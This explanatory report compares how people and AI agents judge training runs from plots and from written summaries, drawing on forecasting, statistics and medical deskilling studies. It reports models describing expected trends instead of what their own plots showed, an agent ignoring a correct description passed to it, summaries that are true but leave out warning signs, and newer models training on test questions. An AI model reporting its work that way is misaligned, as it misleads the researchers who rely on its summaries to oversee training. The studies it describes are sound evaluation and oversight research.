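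The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the score to 60.0%, but the researchers picked these experts using the same 45 answers, so luck inflated the result. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search for papers scored 64.4% on these pairs and 77% on the full set of 1,585.

With 45 pairs, the standard error of each score is about seven percentage points. The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, and the system itself scored lower on them, so the experts may do better on ordinary comparisons.

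Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works, because five people guessing at random would each agree with their majority 69% of the time. The random rate is that high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Wen and colleagues also report that the experts often favored mathematically complex ideas that turned out to be worse.

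The language model's results show that the descriptions contained something to learn. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 also performed at chance, even with the same search tool. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that smaller models trained on past results matched or beat leading ones. The experts had years of experience but had probably never made thousands of such predictions and checked each one.

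Experts sometimes judge their own predictions better than this. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), both the experts and the language models were more likely to be right when they were confident. Wen and colleagues say that task was easier because it involved telling a real abstract from one with altered results. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence may apply less to people who have had some chance to learn the relevant patterns.

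### What people could learn from each signal

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a stable relation between cue and outcome and enough practice with feedback, give a different answer for each kind of forecast:

| Forecast | Is the relation stable? | Does ordinary work provide feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Final level of a smooth loss | Yes | Yes, but only when the run ends |
| Best run in a sweep | Often, if the gap is well above the seed noise | Not for runs that someone stopped |
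| Final reward | Partly, and it varies between projects | Yes, but one project can teach a false rule |
| Coming failure | Only weakly in standard logs | Often not, because engineers intervene |
| Better of two research ideas | Partly | Slowly, and seldom for ideas nobody tries |

People therefore have the best chance of learning to forecast smooth losses. A person could study the small model's 918 logs in about 46 hours, but might need more or fewer than that to learn. The model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, worked with exact numbers and gave its answers as ratios to the last value. A person looking at a plot has to estimate those ratios by eye.

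People might also do better than the programs on failing runs, since an engineer can open more plots, read the model's outputs or inspect the data, but they might not match LC-PFN even on smooth losses. Zhao and colleagues have released the questions and the scoring program, so a team could test this by giving experienced researchers and beginners the same 20% of each run and scoring their forecasts the same way. A second round with three related runs beside each curve would show whether people gain as much from them as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

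## Plots against summaries: experiments on people and on AI agents

An agent's summary of a training run reduces thousands of logged measurements to a few sentences. It can be accurate and still leave out what an experienced researcher would have noticed on the plot. No published experiment seems to compare how well people understand a training run from its plots and from a summary. But statisticians have compared people looking at plots with numerical tests of the same data, and software developers have measured how much AI agents notice in plots that the agents themselves draw.

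### Two runs with the same summary

Suppose an agent watches two runs for 10,000 steps each and averages the loss over every 1,000 steps:

| Thousand steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Run B | 2.48 | 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.43 | 2.46 | 2.40 |

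For either run, the agent could truthfully report that the loss fell from 2.48 to 2.40, averaged 2.43 and never rose above its starting value. On a plot, Run A's loss falls smoothly, while Run B's drops quickly and then climbs twice, higher the second time. Run B may have the kind of weakness that kept getting worse in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, and a researcher would want to investigate before paying for more training.

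Both rows contain the same ten numbers in a different order, so the runs also have the same median, standard deviation, highest value and lowest value. If the first and last numbers stay in place, the other eight can be arranged in 8!/2 = 20,160 different orders (divided by 2 because 2.41 occurs twice), and the agent's report would be true of every one.

The agent could add to its summary the largest rise above any earlier low, which is zero for Run A and 0.06 for Run B. This number would distinguish the two runs, but someone would have to know in advance that it matters, whereas a plot shows the order of events even if nobody thought to ask about it. The number also wouldn't show whether the gradient norm rose at the same time.

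Plots lose information too. K2-Horizon's harmless spike of 0.18 lasted one step, so it would raise a 1,000-step average by less than 0.0002. A smoothed curve that gives each new step a weight of 1% would shrink it to 0.0018. If a plot of that run's 450,000 steps is 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers 450 steps, and software that draws only one step per column will almost always miss the spike. But a researcher can zoom in on a plot, and has to go back to the log to get more detail than a sentence contains.

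### People against statistical tests

People who read plots sometimes see patterns that aren't there. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) mentions a published analysis in which researchers saw separate groups in a plot of gene data, although the groups' gene activity did not differ.

The lineup protocol, which statisticians proposed in 2009, guards against this. As in a police lineup, the experimenter hides the real plot among 19 others, drawn in the same way from simulated data that contain no pattern. An observer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern either, the observer has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

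One of the 19 simulated plots may look odd by luck. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups*, suggest using many observers and giving them different simulated plots. If 11 people each guessed on a separate lineup, the chance that three or more would pick the real plot is about 1.5%. People who look at the same lineup may all notice the same odd plot, so their choices are not independent. Li and colleagues therefore also collected 720 readings of lineups with no real pattern to work out how much agreement to expect by chance.

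Their main experiment was about residuals, the differences between the data and a model's predictions. If a linear regression describes the data well, its residuals scatter evenly around zero. Li and colleagues simulated regressions with one of two faults, which were sometimes very slight. In some, the model missed a curve in the data, so the residuals followed a curve. In the rest, the residuals were more spread out in some places than in others. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 readings of 1,152 lineups.

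They compared the observers' choices with a standard test for each fault. To detect curves, they used the RESET test, which checks whether adding the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the model's predictions improves the fit. To detect uneven spread, they used the Breusch-Pagan test, which checks whether the squared residuals vary with the model's inputs.

| Fault | Lineups the standard test flagged | Lineups the observers flagged |
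|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

The observers found fewer than half of the curves that the test found, and none that it missed. The test is much better for detecting as many faults as possible.

Li and colleagues argue that the observers' lower sensitivity is often an advantage. No model is exactly right, so with enough data a test will flag faults too small to matter. On their logarithmic scale of fault strength, the RESET test began to flag curves at about 2 and the observers at about 3.25. The researchers thought a curve became a real problem at around 3 to 3.5.

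However, they reached that judgment by looking at example plots, so its agreement with people looking at plots is unsurprising. A stronger argument would show that the faults the observers ignored did no harm, for example because they barely changed the model's predictions, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Statistical tests can be too sensitive for comparing training runs. Suppose the losses of two runs differ by 0.001 on average and each fluctuates by 0.02 from step to step. If the fluctuations are independent, a standard test will flag the difference after about 3,200 steps. Someone looking at the two curves would see a single line and would be right to ignore the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' small models differed by about 0.007 on average even when their settings were identical.

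When Li and colleagues made the tests stricter by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 and below, the tests flagged fewer lineups, but still not the same ones as the observers. The observers must have been responding partly to something other than the fault's strength as the tests measure it.

Observers also don't need to know what kind of fault to look for. The RESET test did poorly on a curve with many turning points, because powers up to the fourth could not fit it well. Higher powers would have done better, but an analyst would have to know to include them. The observers needed no such adjustment, though they too found this curve harder than simpler ones.

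In one of the 33 lineups where the test for uneven spread found nothing, the observers found a fault. The residuals spread out at both ends like a butterfly's wings, but there were only 50 points. The observers' choices gave a p-value of 0.026, while the test's was 0.056, just above the threshold. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which contaminated data broke a test's assumptions and observers did far better than the test. That experiment is stronger evidence that plots can reveal what a standard calculation misses.

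Observers were slightly better at noticing residuals that formed a triangle pointing one way than residuals that formed its mirror image, although the test treated the two alike. Readers of loss curves might similarly find it easier to notice when a curve gets rougher than when it gets smoother.

A team could use a lineup when its members disagree about a training curve. Someone worried about a slight rise in the loss could put that stretch of the curve among 19 stretches from healthy runs and ask colleagues who haven't seen the run to pick the odd one out. If several pick it, the rise is probably more than ordinary noise.

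Finding the 19 comparison curves is the difficult part. Shuffled copies of the real curve would lack its ordinary slow drifts, so the real curve would stand out even if it were healthy. Repeating the run with different random seeds would be better, but few teams could afford that for a large model. They could instead use earlier stretches of the same run, after subtracting the general downward trend. Even then, a lineup can only show that a stretch is unusual, and a harmless change of training data could stand out as clearly as the start of a failure.

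### The gorilla in the data

People can miss a pattern in data that a plot would reveal. In 2020, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave 33 students an invented dataset of body mass index and daily steps for 1,786 people. A scatterplot of the two measurements shows a waving gorilla.

The researchers asked 19 of the students to test three specific hypotheses about averages and correlations, and to say whether they could conclude anything else. Fourteen of these students missed the gorilla. The researchers asked the other 14 students only what they concluded from the data, and five missed it.

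Yanai and Lercher reported an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034) and wrote that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla. This overstates the difference, because an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. Of the students without a hypothesis, 64% found the gorilla, compared with 26% of those given one, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to find it. The reported p-value is also from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.040.

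Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a blog post by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, calls the evidence modest. They calculate that the data are about six times as likely if specific hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses make no difference. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now be about 86% sure of the effect. If the calculation allows for an effect in either direction, the ratio falls to three. Wagenmakers and Gronau find the idea plausible but want an experiment with more participants.

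The counts also don't separate students who drew the scatterplot and overlooked the gorilla from students who never plotted the data. An agent summarizing a run could easily skip the plot too. If a researcher asks for the final loss and the benchmark scores, the agent can answer from the last few lines of the log without looking at the curve. Having the agent look over the whole dashboard before answering specific questions would take little extra work, though the evidence for doing so comes from only 33 students.

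### What AI agents see in a plot

After drawing a plot, an AI model can also describe the expected result instead of what the plot shows. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) introduced bluffbench, a test for this developed at Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software.

In the hardest part of bluffbench, Couch and Altman secretly altered 11 well-known datasets and asked models to plot and describe them. One dataset lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of cars. They subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest in the dataset, so the plot showed more powerful cars going further on a gallon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual relationship, in which more powerful cars use more fuel.

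Another part used 13 invented datasets whose names suggested a relationship that the data contradicted. In one, exam scores were unrelated to hours of study, except that students who studied 20 to 25 hours a week did far better than everyone else. The models did better on these datasets but still often missed the surprise.

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave three models similar plots with neutral names such as x and y. The models described 85 to 100% of them correctly, so an inability to read plots was not the main problem.

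Altman and Couch then had a second copy of the model describe the plot without seeing the conversation, and passed its description to the main model. For a dataset in which they had made larger diamonds cheaper, the second copy correctly described a negative relationship. The main model read this and still reported a positive one. The description had kept the important information, but the main model ignored it because it contradicted what the model expected. An agent that combines other agents' reports on a set of training runs could make the same mistake.

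Asking the model to write down the plot's visual features before interpreting it raised the score on the invented datasets to 92%. Neither this nor any other fix helped with the altered versions of familiar datasets.

Newer models improved quickly. Posit lists these record scores on the altered familiar datasets:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
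| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Fable 5 may be better than its score suggests. On almost all the questions it failed, a safety filter had misclassified the question as a sensitive biology request and passed it to an older model. But bluffbench is public, so newer models may have learned about it in training. Posit later tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic conversations, and the trick mostly failed there too, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

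In July 2026, Posit released a harder test, bluffbench2. An agent loads a dataset, makes a few ordinary plots and tables, and then draws a plot containing a subtle sign of bad data, such as two swapped columns or readings from a sensor stuck at one value. In one scatterplot of cholesterol levels, a few points lie exactly on a straight line because one hospital filled in missing measurements with a formula.

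The agent gets a full point for mentioning the problem unprompted and half a point for mentioning it when asked what it sees. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the top score, 16%. That could mean that an agent mentioned about one problem in six unprompted, or about one in three when asked.

Posit thinks the models mostly fail because they can't detect such small details. When the developers made the problems a little more obvious, models usually mentioned them. But a model might also detect a faint oddity and leave it out as unimportant, and the follow-up question only partly rules this out.

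Agents were much less likely to notice a problem when they had added a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being asked. A heavily smoothed loss curve could similarly distract an agent from the raw measurements.

Posit says that any human data scientist would score near 100% on bluffbench and that an attentive analyst would excel at bluffbench2, but it reports no test of people on either. It is probably right that people would notice a reversed trend in a familiar dataset. It has less reason to be confident that they would notice the subtle faults, since 19 of Yanai and Lercher's 33 students missed a gorilla. Posit doesn't seem to have published bluffbench2 scores for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If models have improved on bluffbench2 as quickly as they did on bluffbench, the 16% score is already out of date.

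### Agents that watch training runs

Some agents now read training plots and act on them. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that searches for better ways to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. One agent studies a finished stage of training, proposes new settings and chooses a checkpoint to continue from. Every 15 minutes, another plots the current run over the best run so far and stops the current one if it seems unlikely to do better.

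Fang and colleagues give both agents plots because text summaries alone may miss changes of trend, plateaus and the start of a divergence. Their own test only partly supports this. On a set of music-theory questions, the full system reached 82.2% accuracy. Without plots it reached 82.4%, but its compute efficiency fell to 0.6 times that of the full system. The plots seem to have helped the agent recognize poor runs sooner, but not find better settings. The researchers tried each version only once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

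The choice of measurements mattered more than whether the agent saw them as plots or text. In a separate test using different software, the researchers hid everything except the reward, and the average score fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. On a chemistry task, the KL divergence rose 16-fold and the model's answers grew from about 1,630 to 2,278 tokens without any improvement in its validation score, a warning that a summary containing only the reward would have left out. In response, the agent increased the KL penalty fivefold, and the score then rose from 31.0% to 33.2%.

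Fang and colleagues checked every observation in the agent's diagnoses for the best sequence of settings on each task, and found them all correct. Eleven of the 13 changes the agent made in those sequences improved the validation score. The results are encouraging, but the researchers picked these sequences because they had scored well. They also checked only whether the agent's statements were true, not whether it had left out anything important, so the report on Runs A and B would have passed the same check.

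An agent can also work from numbers alone. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a run's current measurements and settings, along with a record of the model's earlier decisions. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 could change certain settings within fixed limits or do nothing.

In one experiment, Rao and Advani made a small language model overfit by training it on 2,000 stories instead of 20,000. Its validation loss ended at 1.97 without the agent and 0.90 with it, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on all 20,000 stories. They acknowledge that an ordinary early-stopping rule could also have prevented much of the damage.

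They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The agent raised the success rate from 12% to 76% when the settings made the arm too reckless, and from 41% to 71% when they made it too cautious. A healthy run reached 70%. The agent received the same instructions in both cases, so it must have used the measurements to tell which problem it faced.

These results show that numbers can be enough when they include the right measurements and the problem is reasonably clear. They don't show how the agent would handle an unexpected failure, because Rao and Advani deliberately created the failures and made sure the agent could change the relevant settings. They also ran each condition only three times and did not compare the agent with a controller designed for the same faults.

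Before each change, the agent wrote down what it expected to happen, and a program later checked this against the measurements. In the robot experiments, 64 of its 86 predictions were fully correct, 21 were partly correct and one was wrong. Some predictions may have been easy, such as that a larger penalty for collisions would reduce collisions, so these counts don't measure forecasting skill. But writing predictions down first makes the agent's account much easier to check than an explanation written afterward.

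The record of past decisions also seemed to help. In one run without it, the agent changed the settings at all 24 opportunities, often without waiting to see the effect of the last change. With the record, it made an average of 14 changes. The arm's final success rate was 66% without the record and 76% with it, although the 66% comes from a single run.

Agents may still fail to act on accurate information about a run. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,338 attempts by agents to improve a small language model within ten hours. The agents usually started with a favorite method and stuck with it. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74 (2.1%) differed in the training algorithm, the source of the data or the sequence of stages. In the rest, the agents fixed bugs or adjusted details such as the learning rate.

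In a separate experiment, the researchers told an agent partway through to switch methods, and compared the result with what it achieved when left alone from the same checkpoint with the same remaining time. Switching gave better results on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 percentage points, although keeping to one method can be sensible if it is working.

Better reports didn't persuade the agent to switch approaches. The researchers gave it a journal, a library of advice and a second agent that diagnosed its checkpoints. These additions improved its scores, but it followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about changing the overall approach. In one case, the journal recorded that progress had stalled, and the agent wrote a script to try reinforcement learning but never ran it. As with the altered diamond data, the agent had the correct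 information in words and didn't use it.

A final score can also mislead. Lim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for these experiments because newer models either gave very inconsistent results or trained on the test questions. If an agent reported only the final score, a run that trained on the test questions would look like a great success.

The most direct figure on monitoring is OpenAI's estimate that its agents succeed at it 79% of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. Monitoring is therefore one of their strengths. But a single success rate doesn't show whether the other 21% were missed failures, false alarms or incomplete reports, which a team would need to know to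 decide which summaries to double-check.

Choosing what to report is a separate skill. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to rely on their first attempts.

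The tasks did not involve watching training runs, so they are only indirect evidence about run summaries. Models are also improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on these tests, gave an average score of 65% for the leading models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Still, a model that has trouble finding a study's main result may also have trouble deciding which of 60 dashboard panels a researcher needs to know about.

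### The case for summaries

Nobody has time to look at every plot. If a team has 200 runs with 30 plots each, looking at all 6,000 plots for ten seconds each takes almost 17 hours. Amazon's agent, by contrast, checked each run every 15 minutes. Even a mediocre summary is useful if nobody would otherwise look at the run.

Summaries can also be more consistent. A fixed calculation always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas Li and colleagues needed up to 11 people to judge each lineup. Language models vary from one answer to the next, but a team can have an agent calculate the same set of numbers for every run before it writes anything.

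Numbers are particularly good for comparing many runs. On a plot 500 pixels tall with a loss axis from 2 to 11, each pixel covers 0.018, so a difference of 0.01 between two final losses is invisible, though it is obvious in a table. Two hundred overlapping curves are also hard to read, but a researcher can sort 200 final losses in seconds.

Li and colleagues point out that a lineup takes more human effort than a standard test, so they wouldn't use one where an adequate test exists. Likewise, a team that knows a certain failure in training runs begins with growing scores in the last layer should have a program check those scores. Plots are most valuable for finding problems that nobody has anticipated and for checking whether a program's alarm makes sense.

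An agent can easily include the plots in its summary, with the unsmoothed loss shown beside a reference run. It could state which measurements it examined, over which steps and with what smoothing, so a reader would know if it had not looked at, for example, the gradient norm. It could also record a prediction about the next stretch of training, as Rao and Advani's agent did.

A team could test its summaries by reversing the lineup, giving a colleague one summary and 20 loss curves and asking which run the summary describes. If the colleague does no better than one in 20, the summary contains nothing that distinguishes that run from the others. With only Runs A and B to choose from, the colleague would have to guess. This tests whether a summary is specific, but an agent could pass by describing a trivial feature, so the team should also ask the colleague what to do about the run.

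To find out how often the agent misses a problem, researchers would have to open some of the runs it called healthy. If they check 60 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the runs in that group have a problem they would recognize. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to check about 300.

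## Studies of human readers after a machine takes the first look

Someone who spot-checks runs an agent called healthy has to be able to recognize a bad one. Nobody seems to have studied whether machine-learning researchers keep that ability after months of reading summaries. There is more evidence from medicine, where many doctors now use software that marks suspicious spots on a scan or video. Researchers have started to measure how well these doctors do when the software is off.

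### Polish endoscopists with the software off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centers before and after late 2021, when they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctors still did many examinations without the software after that, because it was active only on some days.

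The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterward, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

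But other things changed besides the software. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients of the same age and sex.

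The examinations done with the software on give a reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Even with its help, the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

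Budzyń and colleagues favor the first explanation. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, such software raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. But if they are right that using the software makes doctors worse at working without it, some of those trials may have compared it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already lowered.

The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose smaller drop could be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for two-thirds of the total drop. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

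In one of several replies the journal printed under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the whole surface of the intestine. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails, and recommend scheduled practice with the software off.

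In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors using such software moved their eyes over a shorter distance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They suspect that doctors start looking for the software's markings instead of polyps. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

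Later studies have not confirmed the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

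| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A drop with the same odds ratio as the Polish one lies just outside it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so normal improvement could have offset a loss in skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

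Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software was gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

A third study weakens the timing explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, doctors worked with and without it during the same period, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Doctors who had started with a high rate improved. The study was not randomized, and three years is long enough for other changes to hide a loss.

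*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence for radiology is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which people detected less when they expected help from software, but they may have been making less effort at the time rather than losing skill. The colonoscopy results are ambiguous in the same way, because the detection rate would fall if doctors could no longer recognize an adenoma or if they stopped looking as hard.

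### Learning to read scans with an AI

Beginners have less skill to lose, and they can learn from the software. *Tool and Trainer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases of lung disease, then judged whether each of 30 CT scans showed cancer. For some trainees, the workshop videos included an AI program's outline of the suspicious spot, its estimated probability of cancer and seven measurements.

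Trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop and then worked alone judged 71.0% of the scans correctly. Those who never saw it judged 67.8% correctly, so the gain was about one scan in 30.

The effect was larger in the second experiment. One group used the program for the first 15 scans and read the remaining 15 without it. On those last 15, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout. Another group, whose workshop had shown only the spot's location and the probability of cancer, reached 82.4%.

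The program was right about 25 of the 30 scans, so its answers were fairly good labels. The trainees who worked alone apparently had no answers to learn from. The result therefore shows that people learn more from mostly correct answers than from none, but not that they learn as much from the program as from a verified diagnosis after each case, which the students in the hip and ankle experiments received.

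Trainees who used the program only while judging the test scans were right 75.5% of the time, against 67.8% for trainees with no help, because they raised fewer false alarms. But they caught only about 71% of the cancers, while trainees with no help caught 79%. If an agent had the same effect on people who monitor training runs, they would make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the failing runs.

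Learning from the same program can also make people wrong about the same cases. He and colleagues calculated how often a majority vote among three trainees would be right. For trainees who had seen the AI's output only in the workshop, the vote was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their mistakes had been independent. For those with no AI, the figures were 70.5% and 75.6%. The gap was slightly wider after the AI workshop, but much narrower for the group that had used the program on the first 15 scans, perhaps because these trainees had compared its answers with their own readings.

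People can learn a program's errors if it makes them consistently. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and others in which medical trainees got advice from an AI that always misjudged one type of case. When the trainees later worked alone, they got 26% of such cases wrong, compared with 1% for people who had never had the advice. The trainees also made the same error on ambiguous cases they hadn't seen before. They did slightly better than the comparison group on the remaining cases, so a test of only those cases would have missed the problem.

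None of this shows whether a learner should see the AI's answer before or after trying the case. The study by He and colleagues did not vary the order. A study by Cabitza and Vicente comes closer because it compared advice from an AI with feedback on each case. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 221 participants, who later worked without help. Some of the later cases depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had told them about. The feedback group got 55.8% of these cases right, compared with 48.0% for the group that had received only advice.

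However, the correct answer to all those cases was "positive", so people who had just become more willing to say "positive" would also have scored higher. The feedback group did worse than the advice group on the other cases, 74.2% against 78.3%, and the two groups' overall scores were almost identical. Feedback changed how people answered but may not have taught them to see the hidden sign.

Studies of this kind are still rare. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance. The tasks included screening baggage X-rays and classifying images of livers.

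### When targets are rare

Software that looks first also changes which cases a person sees and how often those cases contain a problem, which can affect how many problems the person misses. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

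Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in a hospital in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target, not that they become worse at seeing it. This is often sensible, since a faint sign of something very rare is usually a false alarm, but it is a bad habit for someone whose job is to catch the exceptions.

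Suppose an agent filters 1,000 training runs, 50 of which are failing, and flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the healthy ones. It flags 45 failing runs and 95 healthy ones, so about a third of the flagged runs have a real problem. Only five of the 860 unflagged runs are failing, or one in 172. A researcher who opens the flagged runs will get used to finding problems, while one who audits the rest will almost never find any and will probably overlook some of those that are there.

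This weakens the random audit of healthy-looking runs. If 60 checks turn up nothing, the true rate of problems is probably below 5%, provided the reader never misses one. If the reader misses 30% of problems, the same 60 checks only rule out rates above about 7%, and getting back to 5% takes 85 checks. The 30% figure comes from mammograms and cluttered pictures. A single loss curve is easier to take in, but a dashboard with 60 panels may be closer to the mammograms.

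The flagged runs also give a distorted picture of what is normal. The agent flagged the 95 healthy ones because something about them looked odd, and the researcher doesn't see the ordinary healthy runs. A researcher could see hundreds of healthy runs a year this way but almost no typical ones. In van Geel's experiment, students who practiced mostly on abnormal X-rays called more normal X-rays abnormal. Those students had seen only 20 images, though, and someone who remembers thousands of healthy runs may be much harder to mislead.

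One remedy Wolfe's group found was short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback. These helped people keep catching targets in later stretches where targets were rare and nobody gave feedback. A team could try the same thing before an audit by practicing on a few dozen runs from a case bank in which failures are common.

### What a reader of summaries could lose

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies kept watching the video, and the trainees in the study by He and colleagues always had the scan in front of them. He and colleagues think the trainees learned because they could connect what they saw with the program's answer. A researcher who reads only a written summary of a training run never sees the curve. The medical studies may therefore understate what such a researcher would lose, and the most encouraging of them may not apply at all.

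One possible loss is exposure to healthy runs, since someone who never opens a plot sees fewer of them. The idea that this would harm an experienced reader's judgment is an inference from experiments on students and from theories that experts compare each new image with a stored sense of what is normal. Any harm would probably come slowly while the kind of run stays the same, and faster after a change of optimizer or data, when the old sense of normal no longer fits.

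Nobody has tested whether researchers make fewer chance discoveries when they rely on agents' summaries. Hugging Face learned that its model ignored persona instructions only because people talked to it, and someone had to read the outputs of OpenAI's models before anyone could count how often they mentioned goblins. These are anecdotes, and nobody has recorded how many hours people spend looking at plots and outputs without finding anything. Researchers could plant oddities in old runs, as Yanai and Lercher planted their gorilla, then give some people the plots and others an agent's summaries and count what each group finds. The group with the summaries might find more, since agents can look at every panel.

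The evidence is strongest, at least for medical images, for the value of comparing one's own guess with the outcome. In Frank's experiment, people who got no feedback on mammograms did not improve. A summary gives the outcome, and usually an explanation, before readers have guessed anything, so they never discover that they would have been wrong. It is reasonable to infer that the same applies to training curves, because nothing about the mechanism seems specific to medicine. Researchers can easily prevent this loss by looking at the plot and writing down a prediction before opening the summary.

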